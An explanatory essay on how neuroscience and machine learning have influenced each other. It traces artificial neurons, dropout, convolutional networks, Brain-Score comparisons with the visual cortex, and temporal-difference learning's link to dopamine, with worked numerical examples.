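# Neuroscience and machine learning: what each has taken from the other, and which is likely to benefit more

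## What it means for neuroscience and machine learning to influence each other

Neuroscience is the study of the brain and the rest of the nervous system. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers write programs that improve with data, instead of writing every rule by hand. Artificial neural networks connect the two fields. They are programs made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, and the units derive from a simplified 1943 model of the nerve cell. These networks now recognise images, translate text and run chatbots.

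Ideas, models, tools and people have passed between neuroscience and machine learning, and researchers still disagree about which field owes more to the other. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) argues that today's large AI models should gain abilities that brains have, such as acting in the world and remembering particular events. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, argues that neuroscientists should check whether the principles behind generative AI also operate in brains. Many people now call the overlap between the fields NeuroAI. *NeuroAI*, a 2024 essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes a virtuous circle in which each field speeds up the other, while Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, concludes that ideas have flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

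### Nerve cells and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells. It has a body, branches that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries its own signal away. That signal is a spike, a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse. Spikes arriving at excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire a spike, and those arriving at inhibitory synapses make it less likely. If enough excitation arrives within a short enough time, the neuron passes its threshold and fires.

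An artificial unit keeps the adding-up and leaves out nearly everything else. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, give the standard form. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinearity, meaning a function whose graph is not a straight line:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

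A unit with inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1 computes a total of 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A common nonlinearity, the rectifier, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the second input rises to 3, the total falls to −0.3 and the unit outputs 0. The positive weight acts like an excitatory synapse, the negative weight like an inhibitory one, and the rectifier like a crude threshold. The nonlinearity is essential because any stack of layers without it would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

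Neuroscientists usually read an artificial neuron's output as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second. The formula for that output leaves out individual spikes, their timing and the chemistry of the synapse. Yang and Wang use the term "artificial neural network" only for models partly inspired by neuroscience whose builders do not make biological accuracy their main concern.

To train the network, an engineer gives it an input with a known answer, measures the error in its output, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a single layer, Yang and Wang derive a rule that changes each weight in proportion to (target − output) × input. If the unit above should have produced 1.0 instead of 0.7, the gap is 0.3. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.2, the first weight rises by 0.2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.06 and the second by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. The bias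 behaves like a weight on an input fixed at 1, so it also rises by 0.06. The same inputs now give 0.86 − 0.185 + 0.16 = 0.835, and one more step brings the output to about 0.91.

Real training repeats this over many examples, and the weights settle on values that work fairly well for all of them. The short rule needs only information available at the two ends of each connection. A network with several layers needs more than that, because a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Engineers solve this problem with backpropagation, and researchers have long disputed whether brains could do anything similar.

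### The shared origin, 1943 to 1958

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published the first mathematical account of what a network of neurons could compute. They began with a page or two of physiology and reduced it to five assumptions. A neuron fires fully or not at all. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same time. The only delay that matters is at the synapse. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. The wiring never changes.

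From these assumptions they showed that whether a neuron fires can represent whether a proposition is true, and that a network of neurons can carry out logic. A neuron that needs two active synapses to fire computes "and" if it receives one synapse from each of two other cells, because both must fire. It computes "or" if it receives two synapses from each, because either cell is then enough. An inhibitory synapse provides "not". Their worked example is an illusion in which a cold object touched briefly to the skin can feel warm. In their network, the "warm" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but inactive on the next step. The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor stays active for two steps in a row.

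*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, places the origins of neural networks "directly in neuroscience". That is about half right for McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, which drew on real physiology but cited only three works, all on logic. McCulloch and Pitts also knew that real nerve cells change with use. They proved that a network with changing synapses could be replaced by a fixed one with the same behaviour, but said plainly that they did not consider this equivalence a factual explanation of learning.

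The psychologist Donald Hebb gave the best-known account of that change in his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*. He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes the first more effective at firing the second. This is now called Hebbian learning, but McCulloch and Pitts had already sketched a similar mechanism, in which a dormant connection becomes a working synapse if it is active when the next neuron fires. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020) traces Hebb's version back further, to his 1932 master's thesis, which drew on Pavlov's conditioning experiments and Charles Sherrington's work on reflexes.

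Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, combined the two lines of thought in a machine that learns. Rosenblatt, a psychologist, presented the perceptron in a psychology journal as a theory of the brain. Sensory points on an artificial retina connect at random to a layer of association units, which drive the response units. A unit fires when its excitation minus its inhibition reaches a threshold. He named Hebb's work as "a source of inspiration", but he criticized models in the style of McCulloch and Pitts as logical contrivances that no refinement would turn into an account of biological intelligence.

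Rosenblatt's learning rule differs from the one in the numerical example. In the basic version, an association unit that has been active gains in "value", so that its impulses count for more next time, whether or not the response was right. A more elaborate version added reward and punishment, and Rosenblatt's group simulated it on an IBM 704 computer. Rosenblatt also saw that the machine could learn to name an object on the left but generally failed when asked for the object left of the square, which requires recognizing a relation between objects. The perceptron did not last in that form, and a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert did much to discredit single-layer networks. The idea that learning consists in adjusting connections survived, and every modern network depends on it.

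### Kinds of influence

People use "influence" for several different things, and a good deal of the quarrel over who owes whom comes from mixing them up.

Inspiration is the most familiar kind of influence, in which a finding in one field prompts an idea in the other. Hassabis and colleagues want AI researchers to look to the brain for algorithms and system designs, and to treat biological realism as a guide instead of a requirement. Inspiration can be strong, as when an engineer copies a wiring pattern from a physiology paper, or so weak that it is little more than a metaphor.

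A model built in one field can also serve as a theory in the other. Yang and Wang give reasons for neuroscientists to use trained networks in this way. Hand-built models struggle with tasks as complex as recognising objects, and they seldom reproduce the varied, irregular responses of a real population of neurons. Trained networks can do both. Researchers can also use them to investigate why a brain works as it does. If networks come to resemble a brain only when trained towards a certain goal, evolution may have selected for that goal. In these cases neuroscience is borrowing from machine learning, even where the network's design was partly inspired by the brain.

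Much of what the two fields exchange is tools. Machine learning programs track an animal's movements on video and trace the wiring of neurons through stacks of microscope images. The Transmitter essay excludes such uses from "NeuroAI" because it considers them no different from applying AI to protein folding. That is a reasonable way to define a research programme, but a comparison of how much each field has benefited has to include them. *The Roles of Supervised Machine Learning in Systems Neuroscience* (Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019) lists engineering solutions first among the four roles it describes. Tools also pass from neuroscience to machine learning, and The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports that machine learning researchers have grown more concerned with causal explanation, a long-standing aim of neuroscience, while neuroscientists have grown more concerned with prediction.

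Finally, each field can be used to check ideas from the other. Hassabis and colleagues call this validation. They say that if an algorithm engineers already use is also found in the brain, engineers have good reason to keep working on it even while its performance is disappointing. This argument from convergence depends on the two discoveries being independent. If engineers modelled a network on the visual system, a later resemblance between the two is weaker evidence that the design is good, because the engineers built in some of that resemblance. Glaser and colleagues describe a more modest check, which uses a flexible machine learning program as a benchmark for simple models of the brain. If the program predicts a neuron's activity far better than the favoured theory does, the theory is missing something.

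### Four questions, tried on dropout

A reader can check a claim of influence by asking who had the idea first, which specific finding the borrower used, which details the borrower dropped, and what changed in the borrowing field as a result.

Large networks tend to overfit, meaning that they memorise their training examples and then do badly on new ones. Hinton and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, reduced overfitting with a training method called dropout. They switched off a random half of the hidden units (those between input and output) each time the network was trained on an example, so no unit could rely on particular partners and each had to learn something useful by itself. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network was 160 errors. Dropout cut that to about 130, or 110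 when a fifth of the input pixels were also dropped. On a large image-recognition benchmark, it cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%.

Hassabis and colleagues state that the irregular firing of real neurons motivated dropout, and they cite the 2012 paper. The Transmitter essay gives much the same account. But the discussion in that paper mentions neither noisy neurons nor the brain. Its only reference to biology is a closing remark on an "intriguing similarity" to a theory of why sex evolved, which holds that shuffling genes favours those that work well in many combinations. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) presented that theory as a motivation for the method. They added a comparison with conspiracies, since ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than one plot of fifty, and also pointed to earlier machine learning work that added noise to a network's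 inputs.

Geoffrey Hinton, the senior figure on both papers, has since given a different account. On a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, he said that dropout came from thinking about neurons that sometimes fail to spike when they should. But the summary of one of his talks in insideHPC's *Brains, Sex, and Machine Learning* (2015) uses machine learning to explain biology, describing how a recent advance, evidently dropout, shows why random spikes might suit the brain better than precise signals.

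These accounts can all be true, since papers don't always record where an idea came from and an inventor's memory deserves some weight. Still, the case for neuroscience as the source rests mainly on recollection, and the finding it cites is very general. Dropout also leaves out most of the biology. Once training ends, the randomness stops and every unit takes part, with its outgoing weights halved to compensate, whereas real neurons stay noisy. The origin of the idea doesn't affect how much dropout reduces error rates.

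### Why "inspired by the brain" is weak evidence

Suppose researchers try a hundred ideas taken from the brain and five work, and a hundred taken from mathematics and twenty work. If they publish only the successes, readers would see the five ideas from the brain that worked but not the ninety-five that failed, and could not tell from the literature which source had the higher success rate.

Machine learning does seem to underreport negative results. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) describes a "chronic allergy to negative results" in the field. Some researchers do not report failures and some journals do not want them, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing more negative results, blames gatekeeping and the incentives researchers face, and lists a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" among the few exceptions. In *Are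 Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?*, Bavaresco (2026) writes that hundreds of equally brain-inspired ideas fail for each one that works. That figure is a guess, since nobody has counted. The bias also hides failed ideas of every other kind, so it gives no reason to think that brain-inspired ideas fail more often than the rest.

It is also hard to know what to credit when a model succeeds. Bavaresco notes that getting even a simple model to train takes long hours of debugging and tuning, after which it is often impossible to say whether the idea from the brain helped or some implementation choice did. The review *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists neural architecture, learning, attention, memory, cognition, creativity and imagination as possible sources of inspiration, so the term "brain-inspired" could describe almost any AI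 research.

A more basic difficulty, Gershman argues, is that computational principles cannot be read directly off recordings of neurons, so a researcher who finds a principle there has usually started with a theory, often one developed in mathematics or engineering. A claim of influence is stronger when the borrower cited a particular experiment at the time, and stronger still when someone has built the system with and without the borrowed feature and measured the difference.

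## Visual cortex and convolutional networks

The convolutional network, the design behind the first great advances in automatic image recognition, is the usual example of an idea that machine learning took from neuroscience. It traces back to the late 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the brains of anaesthetised cats. They studied the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. A neuron there responds to light only in one small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Some neurons, which Hubel and Wiesel named simple cells, fired most to a bar or edge at a certain angle in a certain place. Others, the complex cells, also preferred a certain angle but kept firing when the bar moved a little to the side. To explain both types, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a row of cells with round receptive fields feeds each simple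 cell, and that several simple cells that prefer the same angle in neighbouring places feed each complex cell, which fires when any of them does.

In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this scheme into a network he called the neocognitron. It alternates two kinds of layer. Units in the first kind detect a pattern at a single location, like simple cells, and units in the second respond if the pattern appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood, like complex cells. After several pairs of layers, the last units respond to whole shapes and ignore small shifts in position. The neocognitron learned its patterns without labelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used labelled examples and backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits.

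Engineers then waited two decades for enough data and computing power. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the photographs and the runner-up on 26.2%. Within a few years convolutional networks dominated computer vision.

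### One filter for the whole image

In a convolution, a network slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across an image. At each position it multiplies every pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. For example, a 3 by 3 filter might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over a patch that is dark (0) except for a bright (1) right-hand column, the sum is 3. Over an evenly bright patch it is −3 + 3 = 0. This filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right, and the grid of sums, called a feature map, shows where they are. A pooling step can then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, much as a complex cell does. Backpropagation sets the filter weights during training, so nobody chooses them by hand.

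Local connections and shared weights greatly reduce the number of weights a layer needs. Suppose a layer turns an image of 28 by 28 pixels into a map of the same size. If each of the 784 units in the map had its own weight for each of the 784 pixels, the layer would need 614,656 weights. If each unit is connected only to a 5 by 5 patch, the number drops to 784 × 25 = 19,600. If all the units also use the same 25 weights, the layer needs just 25. Real layers have dozens or hundreds of filters, each with its own set of weights, but the total stays small. Every position in every training image helps to train the same weights, so the network also needs far fewer examples.

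The small patch is modeled on the receptive field and cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 31. Weight sharing, which did not come from physiology, cuts it by a further factor of 784. It assumes that the cells in a layer have identical receptive fields except for their position.

Gershman compared this assumption with what Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959. The simple cells they described varied widely. Some had long, narrow central regions, while others had large central areas with slit-shaped flanks, and the two flanks were often unequal. Receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, while the sharp centre of human vision covers only about one. Some cells responded to one eye and some to both. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also showed that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze, a study Fukushima did not cite. Gershman concludes that physiology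 inspired convolutional networks, but that the assumption that made them practical contradicted the data from the start.

V1 contains cells tuned to every angle at nearly every place in the visual field, so a shared filter is a reasonable first approximation to what the whole population computes. But no known mechanism would let a neuron in one part of V1 copy its synapses from a neuron in another. Engineers took the local receptive field and the alternation of detecting and pooling from biology, left out the variety among cells, and added weight sharing. That addition is a large part of why the networks could learn on the computers of 1989.

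### How researchers score a network against a brain

After 2012, neuroscientists began comparing trained convolutional networks with the visual cortex. They focused mainly on the ventral stream, a chain of areas that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT) and supports object recognition. They usually measure the match by brain predictivity, which is how well a linear map fitted to a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity.

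Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, describe how this works on a standard set of recordings, the responses of 168 sites in macaque IT to 3,200 images of objects. They run the same images through the network and record the activity of one of its layers. They then divide the images into ten groups and use nine of them to fit a linear map from the layer to the recording sites, with a form of regression that first reduces the layer's many units to 25 combinations. They use the map to predict each site's responses to the tenth group and correlate the predictions with the real responses. After repeating this for every group, they take the median correlation across sites, average it over the ten rounds, and divide by the noise ceiling, which is 0.82 for these data. A median correlation of 0.50 becomes a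 score of 0.61. Only the linear map is fitted to the recordings, so the network itself learns nothing from the brain.

The noise ceiling is there because a neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and a model that knows only the picture cannot predict the difference. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the highest correlation that any model could reach with responses averaged over n repeats:

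noise ceiling = √( signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance / n) )

If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is √(1/5), or about 0.45, for a single showing. With sixteen repeats it is √(1/1.25), or about 0.89.

Since nobody can record the signal without the noise, researchers have to estimate the ceiling. A common method is to split the sixteen repeats into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. Here the halves would correlate at about 0.67. A standard correction, which allows for each half holding only eight repeats, raises that to 0.80, and the square root of 0.80 is 0.89 again. Maier and colleagues cite an analysis by van Bree and colleagues, who found that researchers often skip the square root and treat 0.80 as the limit on the correlation, when it is the limit on the share of variance a model can explain. This error raises the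 score of a model with a raw correlation of 0.60 from 0.67 to 0.75.

The method also assumes that the signal is the same on every repeat. If the repeats come from different people, or if a picture becomes familiar, the estimated ceiling is too low and the model's score is too high.

### Networks as models of the visual cortex

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared many candidate convolutional networks with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT). The networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. The team then developed a network for recognition alone, and its top layer explained about half of the variance in IT responses that was not due to noise, well ahead of earlier hand-built models. Researchers call such a network task-optimised because they train it to do a task and compare it with the brain only afterwards.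 Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) write in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the result supported the theory that object recognition is a goal that shaped this part of the brain, but that networks trained without labels have since made this less clear.

Later work, summarised in *STSBench*, found that early layers of such networks predict V1 best and later layers predict V4 and IT, so the order of the layers follows the order of the areas. This suggests that the brain has a similar hierarchy, but it may not need one. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on brain scans of people looking at pictures. A network with a separate branch for each area from V1 to V4 could predict activity without arranging the areas in a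 hierarchy.

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, turned the measure into a public competition and asked whether newer networks were becoming more or less like the brain. Anyone can submit a model to the Brain-Score website, which tests it on data that the submitters cannot see. The scores cover V1, V2, V4, IT and human behaviour in recognition tasks (*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, 2026). Schrimpf et al. (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, defended the approach by arguing that no single laboratory can test models against enough experiments. Researchers have since applied similar scores to hearing and language.

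Brain-Score also led to work that drew on both fields and contributed to both. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, by Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, introduced CORnet-S, a network much shallower than its rivals but with recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it, as connections in the cortex do. CORnet-S ranked first on Brain-Score and beat other networks of its size on ImageNet. When the team varied the circuit, recurrence was the main factor behind both results. Most claims of brain inspiration lack this kind of test, which compares a network with and without the borrowed feature. However, larger networks without recurrence later did better at recognising images.

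### Using a network to drive neurons

Predicting responses to new photographs is a fairly easy test, because the new photographs resemble the old ones. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* describes a harder one, which Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo ran in 2019. They took a network trained to recognise objects in more than a million images and matched its units to neurons in monkeys' V4, in groups of five to 40, by comparing responses to the same pictures. Then they used the network to design images that it predicted would activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images did not look like natural objects, but on average they made the target neurons about 40% more active than natural images did. The team also tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and for most of the neurons they tested, activity in the others increased little.

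In the experiment, the model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic ones.

A theoretical argument in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* helps explain why control is a harder test than prediction. The linear map predicts a response as a weighted sum of image features. Some features, such as very fine detail, hardly vary among natural photographs, so the fitting procedure can give them badly wrong weights and still predict almost as well. An image designed to maximise the response follows the weights and exaggerates those features, so it fails if their weights are wrong. The success of Bashivan's images is therefore better evidence for the model than its accuracy on photographs, even though the fall to 54% leaves much of V4's behaviour unexplained. DiCarlo told MIT News that the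 models were already useful whether or not anyone understood how they worked.

### The case against, and the replies

The best-known attack on this research programme is *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), by the Bristol psychologist Bowers and his co-authors. They argue that people who compare networks with the brain ignore a century of experiments on human perception, and that current networks account for almost none of the findings. In a workshop talk, *Researchers Comparing DNNs to Brains Need to Adopt Standard Methods of Science*, Bowers objected that a benchmark score only measures how well a model predicts a fixed set of data, whereas scientists normally test an explanation by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the result changes as the explanation predicts.

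In photographs of cats, the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur nearly always appear together. A hypothetical network that responds only to fur texture could therefore score highly at predicting a neuron that responds only to cat shapes. Testing on more ordinary photographs would not reveal the difference. Researchers would have to show both the network and the neuron an image that separates shape from texture, such as a cat's outline filled with the texture of elephant skin.

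Defenders of the models have several answers. Kar and DiCarlo (2024) say that these networks have an advantage over older theories of vision because they start from actual images and assign each stage of processing to a brain area, which lets experimenters test them. Schrimpf et al. describe such models as hypotheses that make definite predictions, which neural and behavioural data can refute. Bashivan's study partly answers the complaint about method, since he and his colleagues deliberately changed the image and measured the effect. Linsley and colleagues, who are critics themselves, also list results that suggest "almost none" is too strong. Networks trained to classify objects predict which objects people judge to be alike and which parts of a picture catch the eye, and their pattern of errors has become more like that of humans. Visual illusions remain hard for them without special measures.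 Bowers and twelve co-authors replied to their commentators in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*.

I would not expect either camp to give way over a leaderboard, because they disagree about what a model is for.

### Better recognition, worse predictions

Another kind of objection is based on the benchmark's own results. If training for recognition yields a model of the visual cortex, better recognition should yield a better model, and for some years it did. The Brain-Score team found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its prediction of IT, though the correlation was weaker among the most accurate networks.

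Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, checked whether this still held. They tested 135 networks on electrode-array recordings from the IT of two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 natural images many times, fixating a different point each time, so that the researchers could map which parts of an image excited the neurons. Among the most accurate networks, predictions of the neurons' responses got worse as recognition accuracy rose. A small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. This appeared to be because the neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to the surroundings that usually go with a face, while the best-fitting units of a highly accurate network responded strongly to the background.

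The team then added a training penalty that applied whenever the pixels that influenced a network's decision differed from those people had marked as important in an online game. Six networks trained this way predicted the neurons' activity significantly better than the best standard network in all three sets of recordings.

This evidence comes from only fourteen images per animal, in regions chosen because they respond to faces. But the same reversal had appeared in three IT datasets on the Brain-Score site, and the 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues extended it to hundreds of networks. Networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the neural variance. Beyond that accuracy, their predictions got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

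It is less certain that the decline is a general law. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) covers more than 600 networks, all trained from scratch under controlled conditions, whereas Linsley's team mostly tested networks that other people had already trained in many different ways. In the controlled set, the match with neurons levelled off as networks and datasets grew, while the match with behaviour kept improving. A plateau is therefore well supported, but the decline may be partly due to the particular methods engineers have used to increase accuracy. Either way, neuroscientists can no longer count on the next image-recognition network to be a better model of IT. Linsley's remedy needed new data about human vision.

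### Where the measure stands in 2026

Even before the reversal, there were signs that the score only weakly separated good models from bad ones. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, noted that the best networks explained about 60% of the variance in IT, but that networks much worse at classifying images explained only 5% less. In brain scans, the gap between a trained network and one with random weights was only about 5 to 10% for most visual areas. The linear map can produce much of the fit by itself. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) recounts a test on networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Flexible linear fits failed to match corresponding layers across the networks, while a stricter comparison succeeded, although overfitting may explain part of the linear fits' failure.

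*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* presents this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. It argues that researchers never settled what makes a good model of the brain, so they used predictivity as a stand-in and then selected networks that suit linear regression.

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues reported adjusting the weights of the network at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, only in directions that barely affect its output. Depending on how they steered the adjustments, its IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, while it gave the same answer as before on at least 94% of images. That range of 0.101 is larger than the 0.074 spread across seven different network designs. Part of it came from fitting to the data used for steering. On images and recording sites not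 used for steering, the range shrank to 0.039, still about half the gap between designs. A network's position on the leaderboard therefore depends partly on which weights its training happened to reach, and a lead of a few hundredths is weak evidence that one design is more like the brain than another.

Some of the proposed fixes come from within the field. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) calls for models to match the brain's internal activity as well as behaviour, with the differences between individual brains as the yardstick. Maier and colleagues, including Martin Schrimpf, the first author of Brain-Score, recommend reporting an interval when researchers can establish only a lower bound on the noise ceiling. The interval runs from the raw score to the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling. A network with a raw correlation of 0.50 and an estimated ceiling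 of 0.82 would then score between 0.50 and 0.61, a range wider than the gap between most competing models. The team has tested its analysis on brain scans and scalp recordings, but not yet on recordings from electrodes inside the brain, such as those behind the IT scores.

The dispute over method was the subject of a main-stage debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) on 4 August 2026. The debate was a generative adversarial collaboration, a format CCN developed in 2020 to make scientific disagreements explicit and productive (Simons Foundation, 2021). The question was whether NeuroAI is adopting the right methods and theories for understanding mind and brain (CCN, *Generative Adversarial Collaborations*, 2026). Bowers and Schrimpf were among the eight organisers. A parallel workshop covered what models of neural populations should explain.

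The measure is still in regular use. In November 2026, *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* scored its networks with the 25-component regression and the median correlation across neurons, using data from 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2.

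## Reinforcement learning and dopamine

For convolutional networks, the brain recordings came before the engineering. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, instead began with psychologists studying how animals come to expect food or shocks. Computer scientists turned the problem into an algorithm, and neuroscientists only later noticed that certain brain cells seemed to signal the algorithm's central quantity.

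### From conditioning to an algorithm

Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food after a buzzer and began to salivate at the sound. Robert Rescorla showed in the 1960s that animals need more than repeated pairing to link two events. As Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, animals that receive shocks at the same rate with and without a tone do not come to fear the tone, however often the two coincide.

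In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that surprise drives learning:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

With a learning rate of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. When several cues are present, their predictions add up. This accounts for the shock result if the cage counts as a cue too, because the cage already predicts the shocks, so the tone adds nothing to the prediction. The rule has the same form as one that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960 for training a single layer of artificial units.

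The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event and ignores the timing within it. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wanted both to explain animal learning and to build machines that learn, published a model of conditioning that did include time. Sutton's 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning gave the general method. The learner doesn't wait for the final outcome. It compares two predictions made one moment apart, and the difference is its error:

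δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward that has just arrived, and V is the value of a moment, meaning the total reward the learner expects from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(now). The formula doesn't define what counts as a reward. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has urged AI researchers to study what brains find rewarding from birth.

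### The error moves from the reward to the cue

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a short wait follows, and then a drop of juice arrives. The juice is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The learner keeps one value for the light and one for the wait, both starting at 0. The value of the time before the light stays at 0 because nothing predicts the light.

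On the first trial, the only error occurs when the juice arrives, and it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. This raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial, the move from light to wait produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the value of the light to 0.225, and the error at the juice falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, there is also an error when the light comes on, of 0.9 × 0.225 ≈ 0.20.

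| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error as the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| After long training | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1.00 |

After long training, the expected juice produces no error. If the experimenter withholds it, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

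Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send fibres to many other areas. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) describes how neuroscientists in the late 1980s and early 1990s struggled to explain these neurons' activity, which was related to reward but also depended on what the animal saw and heard, and changed with experience. In 1996 Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski proposed that the neurons carry the temporal-difference error. A year later Dayan and Montague joined Wolfram Schultz, who had recorded the neurons in monkeys, to describe how the recordings matched the theory. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) summarises the pattern. Before learning, an unexpected reward triggers a burst of spikes. After learning, the burst comes at the cue and the reward triggers none. If an expected reward fails to arrive, firing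 dips below its usual rate.

The recordings showed only a correlation. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine causes learning. They used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived, when the natural prediction error should be near zero. The rats then learned about a cue that they would otherwise have largely ignored. The experiment showed that a burst of dopamine can cause learning, but not what the animal learns from it. In the simplest version of the theory, dopamine adds value to whatever came just before. However, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, published in 2020, reported that when experimenters activated dopamine neurons during learning, the cues gained no value of their own. Instead, the rats linked the cues to the events that followed, whether those were rewards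 or other cues.

### What the engineers owed to biology

Gershman supports his view that ideas have flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience by comparing Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper with a chapter they published in 1990. Both drew on largely the same conditioning experiments, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning. If the experiments had pointed strongly to the algorithm, he reasons, Sutton and Barto would have found it in 1981. Instead, they spent years clarifying the general problem of learning from delayed rewards. That work led to a better account of conditioning, and the discoveries about dopamine came later.

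He is right about dopamine. The algorithm came eight years before the proposed match with dopamine activity, and dopamine recordings did not shape it. The algorithm also had an engineering precedent in Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which adjusted its estimate of a position's value towards its estimates for later positions.

His argument about the behavioural experiments is weaker. The 1981 model already learned from moment-to-moment changes in its own output, so Sutton and Barto were partway to the algorithm. Experiments can also help by posing a problem and providing results to check a solution against, even if they don't contain the answer. Animal psychology did both for temporal-difference learning, so machine learning does owe a debt here, mostly to psychologists who studied behaviour and hardly at all to people who studied brains.

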